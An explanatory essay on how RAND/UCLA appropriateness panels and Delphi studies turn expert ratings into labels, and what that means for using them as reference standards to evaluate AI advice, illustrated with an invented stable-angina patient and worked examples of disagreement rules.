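# The RAND/UCLA appropriateness method and Delphi panels as reference standards for AI medical advice

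## Why advice such as "reasonable to defer" is hard to check

The RAND/UCLA appropriateness method turns the opinions of a group of medical experts into a rating of whether a treatment suits a particular kind of patient. The experts read a review of the evidence, rate a long list of patient scenarios from 1 to 9, meet to discuss the scenarios on which they differ, and then rate them all again. Health researchers built the method in the 1980s to find out whether doctors were operating on the right people. It descends from the Delphi method, a way of polling experts anonymously and more than once. Researchers now also use ratings of this kind to score medical advice from AI systems.

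An invented patient shows why such ratings would be useful. A 64-year-old man has stable angina, chest pain that comes on with exertion in a steady pattern because narrowed coronary arteries let too little blood through to the heart muscle. Tablets have cut the pain to a few episodes a month, but his stress test is clearly abnormal, and his cardiologist has offered him a stent, a small mesh tube that holds a narrowed artery open. He describes this to a chatbot and asks whether he needs the stent now. The chatbot replies that early procedures have not been shown to lengthen life in patients like him, that a stent would probably ease his angina more than tablets alone, that some patients who start on tablets have a procedure later, and that it is reasonable to defer.

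### Facts and a judgment in one answer

Most of that reply consists of ordinary factual claims that anyone with access to a medical library can check. The survival claim rests largely on ISCHEMIA, a trial that randomised 5,179 people with stable coronary disease either to early angiography, with a stent or bypass where feasible, or to medication first. *Study Finds No Significant Long-Term Survival Difference in Stable Coronary Disease* (EconoTimes, 2026) gives estimated mortality after 11 years as 25.8% with early procedures and 26.9% with medication first, a gap that chance could easily produce. It also confirms the claim about angina, reporting larger gains from early procedures, especially for people who had frequent pain at the outset. On the claim about having a procedure later, *Initial Invasive or Conservative Strategy for Stable Coronary Disease* (Maron, Hochman and colleagues, 2020)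 reports that 21% of the medication-first group had one over a median of 3.2 years.

"Reasonable to defer" is a judgment that what this man would lose by waiting is acceptable given what he would avoid. He would lose some relief from chest pain but avoid, for now, the risks of the procedure. In the first six months of the trial, about one more patient in fifty had a heart attack or another serious cardiac event with early procedures than without them. The trial report does not establish whether a year of occasional angina is worse than an extra one-in-fifty chance of early harm, so two cardiologists can accept every figure and still disagree about whether to defer the stent.

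A guideline only partly helps in checking such advice. Guideline Central's *Chronic Coronary Disease 2023* (2023) records that American guideline writers give their strongest class of recommendation to restoring blood flow in patients with "lifestyle-limiting angina" despite medication. Readers can check whether a model reports this recommendation correctly. But the recommendation is a committee's judgment about benefit and harm, and somebody still has to decide whether a few episodes a month limit this man's life.

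So an answer can be factually correct and still be bad advice. If the man's scan had shown a serious narrowing of the left main coronary artery, which supplies most of the heart, the trial results in the chatbot's reply would still be true. But they wouldn't apply to him, because the investigators excluded such patients.

### No answer key

To score a test, a clinician or a model, an evaluator needs a reference standard, which is the answer the evaluator has agreed to treat as right. For a scan that suggests cancer, the standard is commonly a biopsy, although pathologists sometimes disagree about biopsies too. People in machine learning often call the reference standard "ground truth", which implies that the answer is certainly true.

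The outcome for the man with angina can't serve as the reference standard for the advice he received. If he defers the stent and has a heart attack next spring, the advice may still have been good, because a sensible decision can turn out badly, and nobody can observe how he would have fared with the stent. Randomised trials get around this problem by comparing groups, and a trial is a very good reference standard for the chatbot's claim about survival.

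Trials help less with the judgment. *The RAND/UCLA Appropriateness Method User's Manual* (Fitch, Bernstein and colleagues, 2001) justifies the method entirely on the grounds that trials often do not exist, or lack the detail doctors need for the range of patients they see, and doctors have to decide regardless.

It is easy to underrate how coarse even a large trial is. The manual reproduces the scheme by which a Spanish panel in 1996 sorted candidates for coronary procedures. For stable angina it distinguishes:

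- six patterns of artery disease
- two grades of angina
- three bands of ejection fraction, the share of its blood that the heart's main pumping chamber pushes out with each beat
- three stress-test results
- two levels of medical therapy
- two levels of surgical risk

Crossing them all gives 432 kinds of patient. ISCHEMIA was a large trial for its field, but if its 5,179 participants had been spread evenly over those 432 kinds, each kind would have had about twelve people, six in each arm. In practice, many kinds would have had none. Maron and colleagues excluded people with serious left main disease, an ejection fraction below 35%, or unacceptable angina despite the highest doses of medication they could tolerate. The sample patient Fitch and colleagues use to explain their method has severe angina despite optimal medical therapy, and would probably have been excluded.

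Maron and colleagues found no sign that the effect of early procedures varied with the severity of ischaemia (the shortage of blood to the heart muscle), age, or several other characteristics. The average result may therefore apply to individual patients better than you would expect from the arithmetic, although a difference confined to a small group would be easy to miss. Even a trial that enrolled only exact copies of the man with angina would measure only how often each benefit and harm occurred, and someone would still have to weigh them against each other.

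The traditional check is to ask a good doctor. That was tolerable while models were plainly worse than doctors, but it is no longer enough. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) tested 101 American generalist physicians on written management plans, and even those with AI assistance scored below many AI systems working alone. If a generalist and a model now disagree about the stent, the disagreement alone does not show which of them is mistaken.

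### From Delphi to the appropriateness method

The Delphi method is an established procedure for asking several experts. Researchers at RAND, an American nonprofit research organisation, devised it in the late 1940s and early 1950s, at first to improve forecasts of matters such as the effect of new technology on warfare. Khodyakov, Grant and colleagues (2023) describe the procedure in *RAND Methodological Guidance for Conducting and Critically Appraising Delphi Panels*. Each expert answers a questionnaire anonymously and explains their answers. The organisers then show the experts how their answers compare with the group's, and each expert confirms or revises them. The rounds continue until the answers are stable, the group agrees, or a preset number of rounds is complete.

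Delphi panelists answer anonymously because, in a face-to-face discussion, the most senior or most stubborn person can sway the others, and a group that wants to get along may talk itself into agreement. Panelists still learn from one another's answers, but anonymity shields them from some of that pressure. Khodyakov and colleagues say this is the main reason researchers consider Delphi results more reliable than one expert's opinion. The method also makes a bolder assumption, that the consensus it produces can count as a form of evidence. Events eventually test that assumption when a panel makes a forecast, but not when it judges benefit and harm.

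Medicine became the biggest user of Delphi from the 1980s on. In the middle of that decade, Robert Brook and colleagues at RAND and the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) developed the appropriateness method to measure both overuse and underuse of medical care. Overuse is giving patients an intervention that is inappropriate for them, and underuse is failing to give them one that is necessary. Fitch and colleagues report that Brook worried medicine had grown so complex that both were happening.

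To count cases of overuse or underuse, the researchers needed a standard they could apply to thousands of medical records. Rates of surgery differed widely between regions, but early results showed that the share of inappropriate procedures was unrelated to how many procedures an area performed. This surprised the RAND team, which had supposed that the busy regions were doing more unnecessary operations. Overuse and underuse could evidently occur in the same place. In 1999 Brook told a US Senate committee about a study in the United Kingdom that found both gross overuse and gross underuse, although doctors there performed a seventh as many cardiac procedures as in the United States.

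Brook and colleagues kept Delphi's private, repeated ratings but added a review of the evidence and a face-to-face meeting between the two rounds. Delphi's inventors had feared the bias such meetings could introduce, but Fitch and colleagues reply that a skilled moderator can largely control it. They also object to the procedure's common description as a "consensus method", because it aims to detect whether the experts agree, and nobody presses them to do so. A reference standard must be able to show that experts disagree when they do.

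### What "appropriate" and "necessary" mean

An intervention is appropriate, in the method's sense, when its expected health benefit exceeds its expected harm by a wide enough margin to make it worth doing, leaving cost aside. Benefit covers longer life, but also relief of pain, less anxiety and better daily functioning. Harm covers death and complications, and also pain, anxiety and time lost from work. In symbols, the condition is

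expected benefit − expected harm > *m*,

where *m* is the margin that makes the thing worth doing. The definition contains no value for *m*, and no common unit in which to subtract a risk of death from a reduction in chest pain. Each expert has to supply both, usually without writing them down. This is the judgment that the library could not provide for the man with angina, and the method hands it to a group of people without removing it.

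Necessary is a stricter word. Fitch and colleagues list four conditions, all of which must hold:

- the intervention is appropriate
- it would be improper care not to offer it
- there is a reasonable chance that it will benefit the patient
- the expected benefit is not small

A stent might well be appropriate for the man with angina without being necessary. Placing one would then not count as overuse, and never offering one to patients like him would not count as underuse.

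### Measuring agreement

When one panel's ratings serve as a reference standard, it matters whether other experts would have given the same ratings. The usual measure is kappa, the amount of agreement beyond what chance would produce. It equals 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at chance level.

Suppose two experts each sort the same 100 scenarios into appropriate and inappropriate:

| | B: appropriate | B: inappropriate | Total |
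|---|---|---|---|
| **A: appropriate** | 85 | 5 | 90 |
| **A: inappropriate** | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| **Total** | 90 | 10 | 100 |

They agree on 90 scenarios out of 100, which sounds excellent. But each of them answers "appropriate" nine times in ten. Two people who did that without reading the scenarios would both say "appropriate" 81% of the time (0.9 × 0.9) and both say "inappropriate" 1% of the time (0.1 × 0.1), and so would agree on 82% by luck. Kappa takes the agreement above that level and divides it by the most that was available above it:

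kappa = (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.44

If the scenarios had been more evenly mixed, with 45 that both experts called appropriate, 45 that both called inappropriate and the same ten disagreements, chance agreement would have been 50% and kappa 0.80. Raw agreement is 90% either way. Kappa is lower for the lopsided list because the experts rarely agreed on which scenarios were inappropriate. At least one expert called 15 scenarios inappropriate, but both did so for only five. Those 15 matter most for catching bad advice. However, kappa depends on the mix of cases, so values from two studies with very different lists are not directly comparable.

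Wu and colleagues had three physicians rate each possible action in their test cases. They report that the three ratings fell within a three-point window for 95.5% of the appropriate and inappropriate actions, a figure that is not corrected for chance agreement. Their paper also gives a kappa of 0.784 between physicians, but this measures agreement on whether a written answer contained a given action, rather than on the ratings themselves.

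The question is whether a structured panel can serve as ground truth for judgments such as "reasonable to defer". Some evaluators of medical AI already act as though it can. Wu and colleagues, for example, used specialists' ratings on a modified RAND/UCLA scale to score models and physicians, and found that many models outscored the physicians.

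## How a RAND/UCLA panel turns a patient scenario into a label

In a RAND/UCLA study, the man with angina would be one row in a long table of hypothetical patients. A fixed rule would turn the panel's second set of ratings for that row into a label of appropriate, uncertain or inappropriate. Fitch and colleagues describe the steps in their manual.

### The evidence review and the list of patients

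The research team starts with two jobs at the same time. One is a review of the evidence, which gives every panelist the same studies to work from and to consult when they disagree about a fact. Where trials are missing, the review also includes weaker studies, such as reports on a series of consecutive patients. Cochrane reviews, the best-known systematic reviews in medicine, generally include only randomised trials and similarly rigorous research. Fitch and colleagues estimate that the review takes six months or more if there is no earlier one to build on.

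The other job is to compile the list of indications. An indication is one patient scenario, defined by symptoms, history and test results. The list should cover most patients considered for the procedure and place each of them in only one row. The patients within a row should be similar enough for one rating to suit them all. The list must also be short enough to rate, but each variable added to make the patients in a row more alike multiplies the number of rows. Lists have run from about 200 indications for gallbladder removal to more than 3,000 for cataract surgery, and those above 2,000 are hard to manage.

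The 1996 Spanish list has no variable for how much the pain bothers a patient. A retired man who seldom climbs stairs and a postman with the same test results could therefore fall in the same row and get the same label.

Every term in the list also needs a written definition. "Positive stress test" and "high surgical risk" can mean different things in different countries, and two experts who read them differently will be rating different patients without knowing it. A Swiss panel on back surgery defined sciatica as acute for the first six weeks and chronic after six months. A Dutch team studying treatments for an enlarged prostate held an extra meeting before the first ratings, where the panel agreed on the population, the treatments and the diagnostic measurements. The first ratings then showed very little disagreement.

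### Choosing the panel

RAND's earliest panels had nine members, and later panels kept that number partly because researchers had written the statistical rules for nine. Fitch and colleagues accept 7 to about 15 members. They consider 7 the minimum for a range of views, and with more than about 15, some people would not get to speak. Organisers usually ask medical societies for nominations and look for recognised leaders in their specialties who have no conflicts of interest and come from different regions and kinds of practice. Most panels mix specialties, because doctors who perform a procedure tend to rate it higher than doctors who don't.

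Fitch and colleagues also suggest avoiding panelists who are highly domineering or known for rigid views on the subject. This probably makes for a better meeting, but it may also remove some of the disagreement that the method is supposed to detect. A reader can't tell from the final ratings how much was removed.

### Rating alone

Panelists receive the review, the list and the definitions by post and make their first ratings alone, usually without knowing who else is on the panel. A rating of 1 means that the expected harms greatly outweigh the expected benefits, and 9 means the reverse. A 5 can mean that benefit and harm are about equal, or that the panelist cannot judge the case.

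The organisers ask panelists to use their own clinical judgment rather than guess what other experts would say, to imagine an average patient who sees an average doctor in an average hospital, and to ignore cost. Reading the review may take five to ten hours. Once used to the format, a panelist rates about 150 to 200 indications an hour, or one roughly every 20 seconds. At that speed some ratings will be slips, and the organisers also expect a few blanks.

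### The meeting

The panel then meets for one or two days. Each panelist gets a copy of the list that shows how many people chose each rating for every indication and marks the panelist's own. One sample sheet shows eight 1s, three 2s, two 3s, one 5 and one 6, so the panelist who gave the 6 can see that nobody else did.

These sheets don't name the panelists. The moderator, usually a doctor but preferably not a specialist in the procedure, has another set that lists each panelist's ratings. Fitch and colleagues advise the moderator to ask how one should approach a patient like this, or whether people are picturing different patients, rather than directly asking an outlier why they differed from everyone else.

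In one example from the RAND/UCLA manual, a single row of the rating sheet covered patients whose stress test was either negative or inconclusive. The panelists split the row because they judged the two groups differently. On the sample sheet, one panelist then rated the procedure 7 (appropriate) for patients with inconclusive tests and 6 (uncertain) for those with negative tests. A split vote on the original row would have looked like a clinical disagreement, when the problem was that the row combined two different groups of patients.

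Fitch and colleagues call this "artifactual" disagreement, a term that also covers fatigue and plain error. Local conditions can produce similar disagreement. A panelist may say that most doctors would recommend bypass surgery for a patient, but that at their own hospital the surgeons are poor and the stents work well. The moderator then reminds them to rate for an average hospital. Before its panel met online, *ESTES recommendations for the treatment of polytrauma*, a recent European consensus on severe injuries, checked for this problem by asking national delegates whether each recommendation could be applied locally and following up when regional circumstances explained an unusual rating.

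Other disagreements remain after the discussion. Cardiologists may think angioplasty (widening the artery from inside, usually with a stent) is highly appropriate for some group of patients, while heart surgeons think it is highly inappropriate. If no study has addressed the question, the moderator should move on. After discussing each chapter of the list, the panelists individually rate every indication in that chapter again, even if they haven't changed their minds. Only these second ratings count towards the label.

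Some studies add a third round, usually by post, to find out which appropriate procedures are also necessary. Panelists rate only the indications already judged appropriate, again from 1 to 9, and a procedure counts as necessary if the median rating is 7 or more without disagreement.

### Why nobody has to agree

Other expert groups do press for agreement. Coulter, Elfenbaum and colleagues (2016), in *SEaRCH™ expert panel process*, describe the consensus conferences that the US National Institutes of Health began in 1977. The panel heard expert testimony and audience comments, then met behind closed doors until it agreed on a statement. Minority reports were possible, but the organisers strongly encouraged agreement. Coulter and colleagues complain that the result was often the "lowest common denominator", since the recommendations covered only what everyone would accept. They are not neutral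 judges, since they write from RAND and the Samueli Institute and were presenting their own panel process, which borrows from RAND's. Still, they have a point, because when a panel has to agree, a reader cannot tell whether nine experts independently thought the same or three of them gave in.

A RAND/UCLA panel can leave disagreements unresolved, and early panels left many unresolved. In 1986 Park, Fink and Brook reported on three panels that rated six procedures. For all but one unusual procedure, the panelists agreed on 42% to 56% of the indications after discussion and disagreed on 11% to 29%. The rest met the definition of neither agreement nor disagreement. Fitch and colleagues think such results are useful because they help show where a new trial would be most valuable.

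Park and colleagues found that agreement was generally better in the final ratings than in the first ones. Coulter and colleagues also report that ratings usually converge in the second round. The discussion may have cleared up misreadings, or panelists may have drifted towards the group, and it's impossible to tell which from the ratings alone. The manual includes a questionnaire that asks panelists afterwards how much the discussion and the group's first ratings influenced them. Their answers help somewhat, but people don't always notice when they have given way.

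### From nine numbers to one word

The label depends on the median, which is the middle rating when they are lined up in order, and on whether the panel disagrees:

| Median rating | Without disagreement | With disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| 7 to 9 | Appropriate | Uncertain |
| 4 to 6 | Uncertain | Uncertain |
| 1 to 3 | Inappropriate | Uncertain |

A panel with an even number of members can produce a median of 3.5 or 6.5. The usual convention rounds these up, so that 6.5 counts as appropriate and 3.5 as uncertain. Fitch and colleagues acknowledge that this is biased towards calling procedures appropriate, and say it favours the physician's autonomy. The alternative is to call both uncertain.

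Disagreement is harder to define. Under one of RAND's early definitions, a nine-member panel disagreed if even one member rated an indication 1 and another rated it 9. After testing several definitions on different data sets, the researchers settled on the now-classic one, under which the panel disagrees when at least three members rate the indication from 1 to 3 and at least three rate it from 7 to 9.

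RAND later restated this as a statistical test, which helps to explain the choice of three. If only one in ten of all the experts who could have been on the panel would give a low rating, three or more of the nine panelists would do so only about 5% of the time. Three low ratings are therefore unlikely to be just a few unusual opinions, and the same is true of three high ones.

However, a one-point change in one panelist's rating can change the label against which an evaluator would score a model, and panelists make these ratings at 20 seconds a row. Suppose the nine ratings are 2, 3, 3, 7, 7, 8, 8, 8 and 9. The median is 7, but three panelists are at the low end and six at the high end, so the label is "uncertain". If one of the 3s had been a 4, the label would have been "appropriate".

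The number of ratings needed at each end of the scale for a panel to count as disagreeing depends on the panel's size. European researchers agreed on four for panels of 11 to 13 members and five for panels of 14 to 16. Four is 36% of an 11-member panel but only 31% of a 13-member one, so the smaller panel needs a larger share of its members at each end.

### A second rule, and a different label

Researchers at the Carlos III Health Institute in Madrid wanted a measure of disagreement that would work for a panel of any size. They started with the range between the 30th and 70th percentiles of the ratings, which covers roughly the middle 40% of the panel. Comparing this range with the results of the classic rule, they found that a fairly narrow range corresponded to disagreement when the ratings were centred on 5, but that it took a wider range when the ratings leaned to one side. They therefore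 set a threshold for disagreement that rises as the ratings move away from the centre, and called it the interpercentile range adjusted for symmetry, or IPRAS.

Writing P30 and P70 for the two percentiles, a panel disagrees when

P70 − P30 > 2.35 + 1.5 × | (P30 + P70)/2 − 5 |

The left side is the spread of the ratings. On the right, (P30 + P70)/2 is the midpoint of that spread, and the vertical bars give its distance from 5 in either direction.

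One of the manual's examples has twelve panelists, who rate an indication like this:

| Rating | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Panelists | 2 | 2 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

Eight of the twelve panelists rate the scenario at the low end of the scale and four at the high end, and the median is 3. Under the classic rule, a panel of twelve disagrees when at least four ratings fall at each end. This panel therefore disagrees, and the label is **uncertain**.

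For the IPRAS test, the 30th percentile is 2.3 and the 70th is 5.8, a range of 3.5. The midpoint, 4.05, is 0.95 away from 5, so the threshold is 2.35 + 1.5 × 0.95, or 3.78 after rounding. The range is below the threshold, so there is no disagreement, and with a median of 3 the label is **inappropriate**.

Both calculations use the same ratings from the same twelve experts, but the choice of statistic changes the ground truth. If a chatbot recommended the procedure to a patient of this kind, an evaluator using IPRAS would record an error of commission, which means recommending an inappropriate action. An evaluator using the classic rule would have no firm answer to mark the chatbot against.

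Under IPRAS, the same ratings can produce different labels depending on how the percentiles are calculated. Nobody in the example gave a rating between 3 and 7, so the figure of 5.8 comes from how Excel, which the Madrid team used, interpolates between the eighth and ninth ratings. Another common formula puts the 30th percentile at 2 and the 70th at 7. The range is then 5, which exceeds the threshold of 3.1, so the panel counts as disagreeing and the label goes back to uncertain.

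Such conflicts seem to be rare. In the first tests, the two rules gave different results on disagreement for 96 of 5,566 indications (1.7%). The share of labels that changed can't have been larger, and was probably smaller, because an indication with a median from 4 to 6 is labeled uncertain under either rule. In the manual's other worked example, IPRAS finds disagreement and the classic rule does not, but the label is uncertain both ways because the median is 4.5.

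The Madrid team chose the constants 2.35 and 1.5 because they best reproduced the classic verdicts, so the close match is not independent evidence that either rule is right. Fitch and colleagues report that several investigators reviewed the cases where the two rules conflicted and thought the IPRAS verdicts more logical. Their preference is understandable in the example, where two-thirds of the panel rated the procedure inappropriate. But a third rated it appropriate, and whether that is enough to withhold a firm label is a matter of judgment.

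### How an ordinary Delphi study differs

In an ordinary Delphi study, the panelists often never meet. Online studies without a discussion can include hundreds of people, and outside medicine the organisers often supply no evidence review. Khodyakov and colleagues recommend fixing the number of rounds in advance, because when organisers keep adding rounds until the group agrees, some dissenters may change their answers just to finish, and others leave. It is not rare for half the panelists or more to drop out.

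The organisers also decide what counts as consensus, often by setting a percentage, such as 75% of ratings above 7. There is no accepted standard, and this decision can matter far more than the choice between IPRAS and the classic rule. When Khodyakov and colleagues tested five common types of measure, the results ranged from consensus on almost every question to consensus on none.

Some studies use the RAND/UCLA scale but change the rule for turning ratings into labels. *Towards an international taxonomy of integrated primary care*, a Delphi study, required at least 70% of the ratings to fall in the same third of the scale as the median, and called everything else equivocal. *Assessment of the appropriateness of the i-CONSENT guidelines recommendations for improving understanding*, which had 14 panelists, called any item uncertain unless the panel positively agreed on it, whereas the manual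 requires only that the panel not disagree. Beaufils, Dejour and colleagues (2023), in *ESSKA consensus initiative*, report that a European society of knee surgeons and sports doctors uses the RAND/UCLA method for treatment scenarios but a Delphi-derived process for general statements. Under that process, a statement is appropriate only if its median is at least 7 and nobody has rated it below 5.

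An invented panel shows how far apart these rules are. Suppose that nine experts rate a treatment 4, 6, 6, 8, 8, 8, 8, 8 and 8:

| Rule | Label | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| RAND/UCLA, classic or IPRAS | Appropriate | The median is 8 and nobody rated it 1 to 3 |
| 70% in the median's third of the scale | Equivocal | Six of nine is 67% |
| Positive agreement required | Uncertain | Three ratings are outside 7 to 9, and the limit is two |
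| No rating below 5 | Not appropriate | One panelist gave a 4 |

Most readers would probably say that these experts favour the treatment. The stricter rules are defensible if the aim is to publish only recommendations that nearly everyone supports. They have a drawback for scoring a model, because they move cases on which most experts lean the same way into the category where the model can hardly be wrong.

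Studies also combine parts of the method in other ways. *Post-acute phase and sequelae management of epidermal necrolysis*, a consensus on the aftermath of a severe skin reaction, took ratings from 52 participants in 18 countries. It divided the observed range of ratings by the IPRAS threshold to get a "disagreement index", and counted anything below 1 as consensus. The index for the twelve-member example would be 3.5 / 3.78, or 0.93. So a reader who is told that a label comes from "the RAND/UCLA method" may learn which scale the experts used, but not much about how they met or how the study counted their votes.

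### The radiologists' and cardiologists' versions

American medical societies have adapted the method to produce ratings for everyday use, as the American College of Radiology (ACR) does for scans and image-guided treatments. ACR (2021) keeps RAND's definition of appropriateness, including the exclusion of cost, but drops the routine meeting. Panelists rate anonymously, and if they don't disagree, the median from the first round is final. If they disagree, they hold a conference call to check whether the scenario was clear and whether everyone had considered the evidence, and then they rate again.

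If the disagreement persists, the procedure is labeled "may be appropriate" and assigned a rating of 5, whatever the median was. A panel that considered benefit and harm evenly balanced could also produce a 5, so the category definitions in *appropriateness rating* add the words "with disagreement" to distinguish the two cases.

The college also publishes the votes behind its labels, so evaluators can apply whichever rule for disagreement they prefer. One scenario in ACR's appendix on *Suspected Pulmonary Embolism* is a patient with a suspected clot in the lungs, low or intermediate risk, and a negative D-dimer, a blood test for clotting. For this patient, ACR gives a chest CT without contrast dye a rating of 2, "usually not appropriate". Fourteen of the 18 panelists rated it from 1 to 3, three rated it from 4 to 6, and one gave it a 9. RAND's strictest early rule would have counted this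 as disagreement, because the votes included both a 9 and eight 1s.

The American College of Cardiology (ACC) calls its ratings appropriate use criteria. A writing group composes the scenarios and an independent panel rates them, a stricter separation than in the RAND/UCLA method, where panelists may revise the list of scenarios during the meeting. *ACC Appropriate Use Criteria Methodology Update* (ACC, 2018) reports that most of the raters do not primarily perform the procedure in question. The panel also includes an expert in statistics and another in trial design, whom the college added to comply with mandates from the agency that runs Medicare.

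Both societies have softened RAND's bottom label, "inappropriate". The radiologists write "usually not appropriate". For stents and bypass surgery in stable coronary disease, ACC (2017) adopted the term "rarely appropriate care". The radiologists say they did this because something about a particular patient may lead the doctor to a different decision. A model that recommends a "rarely appropriate" stent has therefore not necessarily made a mistake, but it should be able to identify what is unusual about the patient.

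The cardiologists' ratings also differ from RAND's in that they consider cost. *ACC Clinical Policy Documents* lists it among the factors in ACC's ratings, along with the evidence, alternative tests and physicians' judgment, while RAND panelists are told to ignore it. An expensive scan with a small benefit could therefore be "appropriate" under RAND's definition but only "may be appropriate" under the cardiologists', even if both panels agree about what it does for the patient. Anyone who pools labels from the two sources to score a model is mixing ratings that consider cost with ratings that don't.

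### What makes a panel report credible

Khodyakov and colleagues end their guidance with a 16-item checklist for judging a Delphi study. Four items count most:

- whether the ratings were anonymous
- whether panelists had a chance to revise them
- whether each panelist saw their own answers beside the group's
- whether the organisers used statistics to determine the group's view

Failing any of these tests should lower the study's overall grade by at least one step. A RAND/UCLA panel can pass the anonymity test even though its members meet, as long as nobody can trace a rating to the person who gave it.

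The other items cover details a reader can look for in the published report, such as how the organisers recruited panelists, how many dropped out in each round and who paid for the work. Khodyakov and colleagues also recommend running at least two panels at once, with experts randomly assigned to each, and comparing the results. They say a study that earns the top grade provides "a reasonable representation of panelists' views", but the checklist does not test whether those views are correct.

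They particularly stress choosing the consensus measure before collecting data and registering the plan publicly, so that nobody can try several measures and keep the most convenient. For a RAND/UCLA panel, a sufficiently detailed plan would specify the disagreement rule, the percentile formula if the rule is IPRAS, and how to treat medians such as 6.5. If the organisers also publish the full spread of ratings for each indication, as the radiologists do, other people can check how many labels depend on those choices.

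## What a panel must be asked to judge whether deferral is reasonable

A RAND/UCLA panel that considered the man with angina would have rated the stent. Fitch and colleagues describe each row of the Spanish coronary list as a choice between a procedure to restore blood flow and continued medical therapy. The chatbot's advice was slightly different. It recommended continuing the tablets for now and keeping the stent in reserve. To score this advice, an evaluator must work out what the panel's rating of the stent implies about waiting.

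A rating of 9 for the stent doesn't imply a 1 for deferral, because a patient can have two good options. One panel rated three treatments for an enlarged prostate, each against no active treatment. It rated both surgery and an alpha-blocker, a tablet that relaxes the muscle around the outlet of the bladder, appropriate for a man of 70 or over with severe symptoms who had never tried the drug. His doctor could therefore put off the operation and try the tablet without contradicting the panel. The software that presented these ratings let doctors select watchful waiting as their own choice, but it displayed panel verdicts only for the three treatments.

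### What each label implies about waiting

| Label for acting now | What follows for deferral |
|---|---|
| Necessary | Deferral is wrong |
| Appropriate but not necessary | Acting and deferring can both be reasonable |
| Uncertain | The panel has not settled the matter |
| Inappropriate | Not acting now is right |

The first row follows from the definition, since a procedure is necessary only if not offering it would be improper care. If a procedure is necessary and a chatbot tells the patient it is fine to wait, the chatbot makes an error of omission, meaning it leaves out an appropriate action. The patient can still decline. Necessity concerns whether to offer the procedure, not how soon to do it, and some patients who need a bypass can safely wait a few weeks.

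"Reasonable to defer" fits best in the second row. Fitch and colleagues want moderators to tell panelists that "not necessary" means only that the procedure does not have to be done. The procedure may have few risks but a small chance of helping, or it may be almost certain to help but only a little. In either case, watchful waiting may be just as appropriate.

However, a procedure also gets this label by default when the panel disagrees about necessity. Suppose nine panelists rate the necessity of a stent 2, 3, 3, 8, 8, 8, 9, 9 and 9. Six think it would be improper not to offer the stent, but because three disagree, the label is "appropriate but not necessary". An evaluator who took that label as permission to defer would be following the view of three panelists over that of the other six.

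Many panels never rate necessity, so an evaluator cannot tell the first two rows apart. There is also no typical proportion of appropriate procedures that are necessary for the evaluator to assume instead. Fitch and colleagues suggest that almost all appropriate bypass operations may also be necessary, while most appropriate endoscopies (examinations of the gut with a camera) may not be.

### Three kinds of "uncertain"

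Fitch and colleagues describe three patterns of ratings that put the median in the middle of the scale. Most panelists may rate near the middle, the panel may split into two camps, or the ratings may be scattered along the whole scale. A split also makes the label "uncertain" when the median lies outside the middle.

Two of these patterns appear in the ratings of a 14-member European panel on endoscopy. The panelists rated whether to look for a cause in the upper gut in patients with atypical chest pain, no known coronary disease and normal heart tests. The first row below is invented for comparison.

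| Pattern | Rated 1 to 3 | Rated 4 to 6 | Rated 7 to 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near the middle (invented) | 1 | 12 | 1 |
| Two camps (treatment for acid reflux had worked) | 8 | 1 | 5 |
| Scattered (no reflux treatment tried) | 6 | 3 | 5 |

All three rows are labeled "uncertain", but they differ in how well they support a chatbot's answer that it is reasonable to defer the endoscopy. In the first row, nearly all panelists think benefit and harm are close, so either course is defensible and the chatbot's answer deserves credit. A separate box for panelists who cannot judge the case would keep their 5s out of this row.

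In the second row, almost none of the panelists think the decision is close. Eight are against the endoscopy and five are in favour, so a good answer would tell the patient that specialists disagree. Nobody asked the five whether the endoscopy could wait. Even they might have accepted a delay, since rating a procedure as appropriate does not mean it must be done now.

The scattered votes are the hardest to use. The panelists may have been picturing different patients, or they may have had too little evidence. An evaluator could reasonably leave these cases out of the score, or credit a model that asks for the missing information.

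The American cardiologists' middle category has the same problem. *Appropriate Use Criteria for the Treatment of Patients With Severe Aortic Stenosis* (Bonow, Brown and colleagues, 2017) defines "may be appropriate" to cover variable evidence, variable agreement and variation among patients. According to the paper, the label implies a need for more research, more information about the patient, or both. These needs are quite different for a chatbot, which can ask the patient another question but cannot run a trial.

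### When "inappropriate" means "not yet"

An operation that is inappropriate today can be appropriate next month, so the bottom row of the mapping is less safe than it looks. Hysterectomy, the removal of the womb, is one example. In *Hysterectomy*, Leape, Bernstein and colleagues (1997) turned a panel's ratings into recommendations for doctors. Fitch and colleagues reproduce one of the resulting flow charts, which covers women who have not reached menopause and have abnormal bleeding of unknown cause. Surgery is inappropriate if nobody has sampled the womb lining. If the sample shows no disease, surgery is still inappropriate until the woman has tried hormone treatment or had her existing treatment adjusted. After that, she becomes a possible candidate for surgery.

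*The appropriateness of recommendations for hysterectomy* (Broder, Kanouse and colleagues, 2000) applied a RAND/UCLA panel's ratings to 497 women who had a hysterectomy in Southern California between 1993 and 1995. By that standard, doctors had recommended 70% of the operations inappropriately. This does not necessarily mean that most of these women should never have had the operation.

But a summary by the Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, *Hysterectomy is often recommended for indications judged inappropriate by established criteria*, reports that only 14% of the women had conditions for which the panel would have rejected surgery whatever their doctors had tried first. The usual problem was that doctors had skipped a step. Among women with pelvic pain, 77% had not had a surgical inspection of the abdomen to look for other causes. Among those with abnormal bleeding, 45% had no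 sample taken, and 21% of women with pain or bleeding had neither received nor been offered a trial of medical treatment. Some of these women would presumably have needed a hysterectomy anyway.

The endoscopy panel's ratings show the same effect. If the patient had not yet had heart tests, the median rating was 1 or 2, depending on whether the patient had tried reflux treatment and how well it had worked. If heart tests were normal and reflux treatment had failed, the median was 8.

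Suppose two chatbots advise a woman with abnormal bleeding against a hysterectomy. One explains that her doctor should first take a tissue sample, usually to rule out cancer, and the other tells her that she doesn't need surgery. Both answers match the panel's label of "inappropriate", but the second could delay a cancer diagnosis. An evaluator needs to know the reason for the label to tell the two answers apart.

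### What the rating leaves out

A rating of the stent doesn't specify how long the man with angina would defer, so the same number would apply to six weeks or ten years. Where queues are long, a patient who puts off the decision may also face a second wait when he changes his mind. Bernstein and colleagues (1997) found that patients waited a median of 17 days for bypass surgery in New York, 59 in Sweden and 72 in the Netherlands. In Sweden and the Netherlands, 0.8% of bypass candidates died while on the waiting list.

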